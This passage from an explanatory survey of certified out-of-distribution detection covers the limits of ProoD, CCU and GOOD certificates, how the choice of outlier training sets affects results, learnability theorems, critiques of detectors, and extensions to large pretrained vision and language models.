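| Camera movement that shifts an edge by one pixel | 0.20 | 0.80 | 60 |
| Snowflake in front of dark fur | 0.20 | 0.95 | 75 |

The certificate for the chimpanzee photograph therefore doesn't cover the same chimpanzee in fog or from another angle, let alone a different animal. Each new photograph needs its own certificate, which may be much weaker. Even a radius of 8/255 allows each pixel to change by only eight brightness levels, so local certificates protect against faint digital tampering and slight sensor noise, but not against the variety of pictures a camera might take.

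In principle, a certificate could cover a different set of changes, such as all fog up to a certain density. Meinke and colleagues say that ProoD's architecture could be used for other sets of changes, but that this would require moving beyond IBP.

A change in weather or viewpoint doesn't by itself make an input OOD in the sense used here. A dog in fog is still a dog, so low confidence about it may be a mistake. An OOD animal such as a chimpanzee should get low confidence with or without fog.

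### Can a valid image be far away?

The asymptotic guarantees have the opposite limitation, because they apply at distances that valid images may never reach. The proofs for ReLU networks and for ProoD multiply an image by a growing number, but a photograph with one fully white pixel leaves the valid range when multiplied by anything above 1. The all-white image is the farthest valid image from the origin, at a distance of 55.4. Meinke and colleagues searched for exceptions to ProoD's theorem at distances of 100 and 1,000, both beyond any valid image.

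They also started from CIFAR-100 photographs and followed 100 straight lines outward in random directions. Average confidence eventually rose to the maximum for every network except GOOD and ProoD, including networks that gave low confidence on the original photographs. But these lines soon leave the valid pixel range of 0 to 1. Even from a uniformly grey image, the first pixels leave it after a distance of about 16.

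CCU needs a different comparison because distance in its theorem is measured relative to how much the training images vary in each direction. By this measure, some valid images are very far from the training data. Suppose the training images have a standard deviation of only 0.03 in half of the 3,072 directions. Uniform noise has a standard deviation of 0.29 in every direction, so it deviates by nearly ten training standard deviations in each of those 1,536 directions. This puts it about 380 units from the average training image, while a typical training image is about 55 units away.

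CCU's guarantee of low confidence covers images far from the training data, including the noise that Meinke and Hein used to test it. But an unfamiliar photograph has much the same overall statistics as the training photographs and is about as close to their average as they are, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

### Dependence on the training outliers

CCU, GOOD and ProoD all learn what counts as unfamiliar from a set of outliers, and Meinke and colleagues list the need for a suitable set as a limitation of ProoD. Most of the early results used 80 Million Tiny Images, whose creators later withdrew it because of offensive class labels. The Tübingen papers never used the labels, but Meinke and colleagues supported the withdrawal and switched to a shrunken version of OpenImages.

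The switch revealed how much the earlier results depended on the outliers. Even after researchers remove the CIFAR images from Tiny Images, the remaining outliers still come from the same source as the CIFAR-100 test images. The table compares Meinke and colleagues' ordinary AUCs for outlier exposure with the two sets of outliers:

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar images | Plain network | Exposed to Tiny Images | Exposed to OpenImages |
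|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.0% | 96.1% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 77.7% | 83.9% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 93.8% | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 81.9% | 92.8% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 93.1% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Classrooms | 76.4% | 97.4% | 100.0% |

Both sets of outliers help detect house numbers and classrooms as unfamiliar. Tiny Images raised the AUC for separating the two CIFAR datasets by about six percentage points in both directions, while OpenImages raised it by one point in one direction and slightly lowered it in the other.

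The CIFAR-10 network exposed to OpenImages had an AUC of 99.7% on other OpenImages photographs, compared with 84.0% for the plain network. On Tiny Images, its AUC was 93.6%, only 2.5 points above the plain network. Both collections contain many kinds of objects, so their content is unlikely to explain the difference. More likely, the network learned to recognise how OpenImages photographs look after shrinking. That would also help with the shrunken classroom photographs, but not with Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10's pictures.

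ProoD's guaranteed AUC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 was less sensitive to this choice, at 41.9% with Tiny Images and 46.1% with OpenImages. The certified part of the detector may be too weak to exploit the similarity between Tiny Images and CIFAR-100.

How well an extra output class catches unfamiliar images also depends on the outliers used in training. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It put bottles and cans in the extra class, but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

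### What familiar data alone cannot teach

Unless a detector rejects every input, it cannot be guaranteed to work against every unfamiliar source, because a source could produce only inputs that the detector accepts as familiar. Any guarantee for such a detector therefore depends on which outliers it faces. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) studied the limitations of detectors that use deep generative models, and other researchers have asked which assumptions would make detection possible in general.

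Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider a learner that trains only on familiar examples. It is given a family of possible pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, but not which pair is the real one. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must find a rule that separates the two distributions with an error rate within ε of the best possible. Detection is uniformly learnable if a number of examples fixed in advance is enough for every pair in the family. It is non-uniformly learnable if the learner always stops eventually but may need more examples for some pairs than for others.

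Fang and colleagues showed in 2022 that detection isn't uniformly learnable when the learner chooses from a class of rules of limited complexity, even under the natural assumption that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Under the same assumption, Garov and Chaudhuri prove that even non-uniform learning is impossible, whatever rules the learner uses, which disproves a conjecture from the earlier work.

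Suppose a learner has seen 1,000 familiar numbers spread between 0 and 1. The familiar data may fill the whole interval, or they may lie in a million narrow bands with unfamiliar inputs in the gaps. The learner should accept a number from a gap only in the first case, but 1,000 examples are too few to tell the two cases apart. More examples would eventually reveal the million bands, but whenever the learner stops, even narrower bands would still look like a full interval.

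Stronger assumptions make detection learnable:

| Assumption about the data | Learnable if the number of examples may vary | Learnable with a number fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of more than τ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Yes | Yes, if the familiar data have a limited extent |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities changes only gradually | Yes | Yes, if the familiar data have a limited extent |
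| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| No overlap, a convex familiar region and a density for the familiar data | Yes | No, even if the familiar data have a limited extent |

In the case with a gap, the learner can simply accept every input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and false alarms become rarer as the number of examples grows.

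The number of examples can still be impractical. Suppose the familiar data fill a cube with sides of length 1, and τ is 0.1. One way to ensure the rule accepts the whole cube is to divide it into cells with a diagonal of 0.1 and collect an example from each. This takes 10 cells in one dimension, 200 in two and 10¹⁵ in ten. Photographs fill only a thin part of their 3,072-dimensional space, so the count for the full space would be far too high, but nobody knows how thin that part is.

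Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. For example, a gap is more plausible in the features of a well-trained network than in raw pixels. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, similarly argues that some conditions of the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and that other conditions are both necessary and sufficient for learning in some practical settings.

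These theorems are compatible with the certificates. Each certificate bounds a trained network's confidence around one given image, while the theorems concern whether low bounds will extend to untested images. CCU, GOOD and ProoD also train on outliers, so the theorems for learners without outliers don't apply to them directly. The choice of outliers is in effect an assumption about which unfamiliar inputs will occur, and no theorem establishes whether that assumption is right.

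### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues doubt that a classifier's features contain the necessary gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A network trained to distinguish cars from trucks needs only the features that separate those two classes, and these may not distinguish trucks from dogs. When they trained a small network on these two CIFAR-10 classes, its confidence on dogs was nearly the same as on trucks. Another network, trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, produced almost the same features for dogs as for cats. A detector based on distance between features separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of only 53.7%.

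To estimate how much of this error no detector could avoid, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, giving it information a real detector would not have. Even with features from DINOv2, a large vision model trained on images from the internet, its AUC on a difficult test set was more than five percentage points short of perfect. They call this error irreducible for any method that uses the same features, but the experiment shows only that a linear classifier cannot avoid it. A more flexible classifier might do better.

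Li and colleagues also criticize Bayesian networks, whose uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though collecting more of that data doesn't make unfamiliar inputs less common. They applied a last-layer Laplace approximation to a network's features and found that it became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs with more training data, approaching the performance of the ordinary network.

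They also object to detectors that use only the density of familiar data. In their example, familiar and unfamiliar numbers follow bell curves centred at 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Using the correct familiar density as the score gives an AUC of 85.5%. A bell curve centred far to the left describes the familiar data very badly, but it gives 92.1% because it ranks every smaller number as more familiar. The best score depends on where the unfamiliar inputs are, which cannot be worked out from the familiar density.

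#### What outlier exposure costs on shifted images

Outlier exposure does provide information about unfamiliar inputs, but Li and colleagues found that it can reduce accuracy on familiar classes in altered form. They trained two versions of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes through the data, one normally and one with pictures from 597 ImageNet classes as outliers. They repeated this with three random seeds and tested the networks on three sets of images that still showed CIFAR-10 classes:

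- STL-10, a set of photographs from a different source, without the one class that CIFAR-10 lacks.
- CINIC-10, a larger set with the same ten classes.
- CIFAR-10-C, which alters CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of damage, including blur, snow and fog.

Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the unfamiliar datasets, though not on handwritten digits. But it cut accuracy on the altered and differently sourced images by more than 10%. Li and colleagues argue that accuracy fell because the method trains a network to be unsure about a large and varied set of images.

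The choice of outliers may have made the drop larger. STL-10, CINIC-10 and the outliers all contain photographs from ImageNet, so the network may have learned to be unsure about ImageNet photographs in general. That would not explain the loss on CIFAR-10-C, which consists of altered CIFAR-10 images. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, training with similar outliers lowered accuracy on standard CIFAR-10 test images by only half a percentage point, so testing only on standard images can miss most of the loss.

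Li and colleagues didn't test any certified detectors, but their result is relevant to ProoD because ProoD's classifier is also trained with outlier exposure. The classifier's 94.99% accuracy on standard CIFAR-10 images doesn't show how well it would label dogs in fog. Attaching the discriminator to a normally trained classifier would avoid any loss in accuracy from outlier exposure, but the discriminator might still lower confidence on images of dogs in fog.

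#### What the critics recommend

Li and colleagues conclude that developers should decide whether a system needs to handle altered inputs correctly or flag them, because methods that help with one goal can harm the other. They consider an "anything else" class the most natural remedy, but only if its examples represent the inputs the system will receive, a condition they think is often unrealistic. They recommend methods that at least try to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution.

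CCU and ProoD already try to do this with their weight q, which they learn from both familiar and unfamiliar images, so the criticism of ordinary confidence scores applies less to them. The concern about unrepresentative outliers remains in full. A poor estimate of q can still come with a valid certificate, as ProoD's weak discriminator for CIFAR-100 showed.

### How training affects detection

Detection also depends on how the classifier was trained on familiar images. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors that work without retraining the network, using 56 networks and eight unfamiliar datasets. Every network had the same 50-layer architecture and was trained on ImageNet, so differences between networks came from the training method alone.

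Krumpl and colleagues found that detection of unfamiliar images improves with a classifier's accuracy only up to a point, though researchers often assume that the two improve together. Among networks less accurate than the standard one, which scored 76.19%, those with higher accuracy tended to have a higher AUC. The rank correlation was 0.38, where 1 would mean that the two rankings agree perfectly. Most of these networks had trained on attacked images, which lowers accuracy. Above 76.19%, the correlation was only −0.08, which suggests that further gains in accuracy stop helping but do little harm.

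Some modern training methods made unfamiliar images harder to detect. MixUp and CutMix, which train on blends or collages of two images, made the features of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. The detector ReAct, which clips unusually large feature values, became clearly worse with the more accurate networks, while the detector GEN, which uses the spread of the class probabilities, hardly changed. Krumpl and colleagues conclude that no detector is best for all training methods.

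They tested no certified detectors, but a training method that lowers confidence on familiar images would also lower ProoD's guaranteed AUC.

### Large pretrained models

Larger models trained on more data detect unfamiliar images better, but they still miss many. Li and colleagues used ImageNet as the familiar data and pictures of other ImageNet categories as the unfamiliar data. With a softmax confidence threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, an ordinary 50-layer network also accepted 77.4% of the unfamiliar ones. A large version of CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, accepted 68.6%, and the largest DINOv2 model accepted 56.2%.

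They also found high rates for text. BART, a language model, was trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy was 96.3% on familiar sentence pairs. Flagging unfamiliar pairs by BART's low confidence missed 95.6% of the pairs from SNLI, which come from image captions, and 82.6% of those from QNLI, which come from questions about Wikipedia articles. SNLI uses the same three labels, so BART's confidence on it may often be justified, and the result is not clearly a failure.

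Newer methods improve these scores without proving a bound. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents SynOOD, which creates difficult outliers for CLIP. For a picture of a panda, a language model that can interpret images lists other things in the scene, like bamboo or a railing. A diffusion model then gradually replaces the panda with them, guided by a detection score, until the picture is barely unfamiliar. SynOOD trains a small layer on top of CLIP with these pictures and adjusts some of the text features that represent unfamiliar labels. On the ImageNet benchmark, it raised the AUC by 2.8% and reduced the false positive rate by 11.1% compared with earlier methods.

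Some of the guarantees could in principle cover such models. Conformal false alarm rates and randomised smoothing both work with networks of any size, though smoothing needs many passes through the network, which would take a lot of compute with a large model.

ProoD's formula applies to any image classifier that outputs class probabilities, including CLIP with a fixed list of labels. Meinke and colleagues used no classifier larger than a 50-layer network, so their results don't show how well the formula would work for a model with thousands of labels. The certificate would come entirely from the small discriminator, and its near-chance performance on CIFAR-100 is not encouraging. CLIP was also trained on pictures of almost everything, so "unfamiliar" could only mean that an image matches none of the listed labels.

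Language models fit this framework less well. Text consists of discrete words and word fragments, so it cannot change by a small amount such as 0.01. A model represents each fragment as a list of numbers, and a certificate could cover a small ball around those numbers, but almost no point in the ball would correspond to real text. An attacker who replaces a word makes a much larger change. The asymptotic theorems require inputs that move ever further from the training data, which real text also cannot do because it is discrete.

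Low confidence also means something different for a model that writes text. A classifier has low confidence when it gives all its classes similar probabilities. A language model that gave all possible next tokens similar probabilities would produce gibberish, and one that answers "I don't know" may give each word a probability close to 1. A guarantee for language models would need to define low confidence for whole answers.
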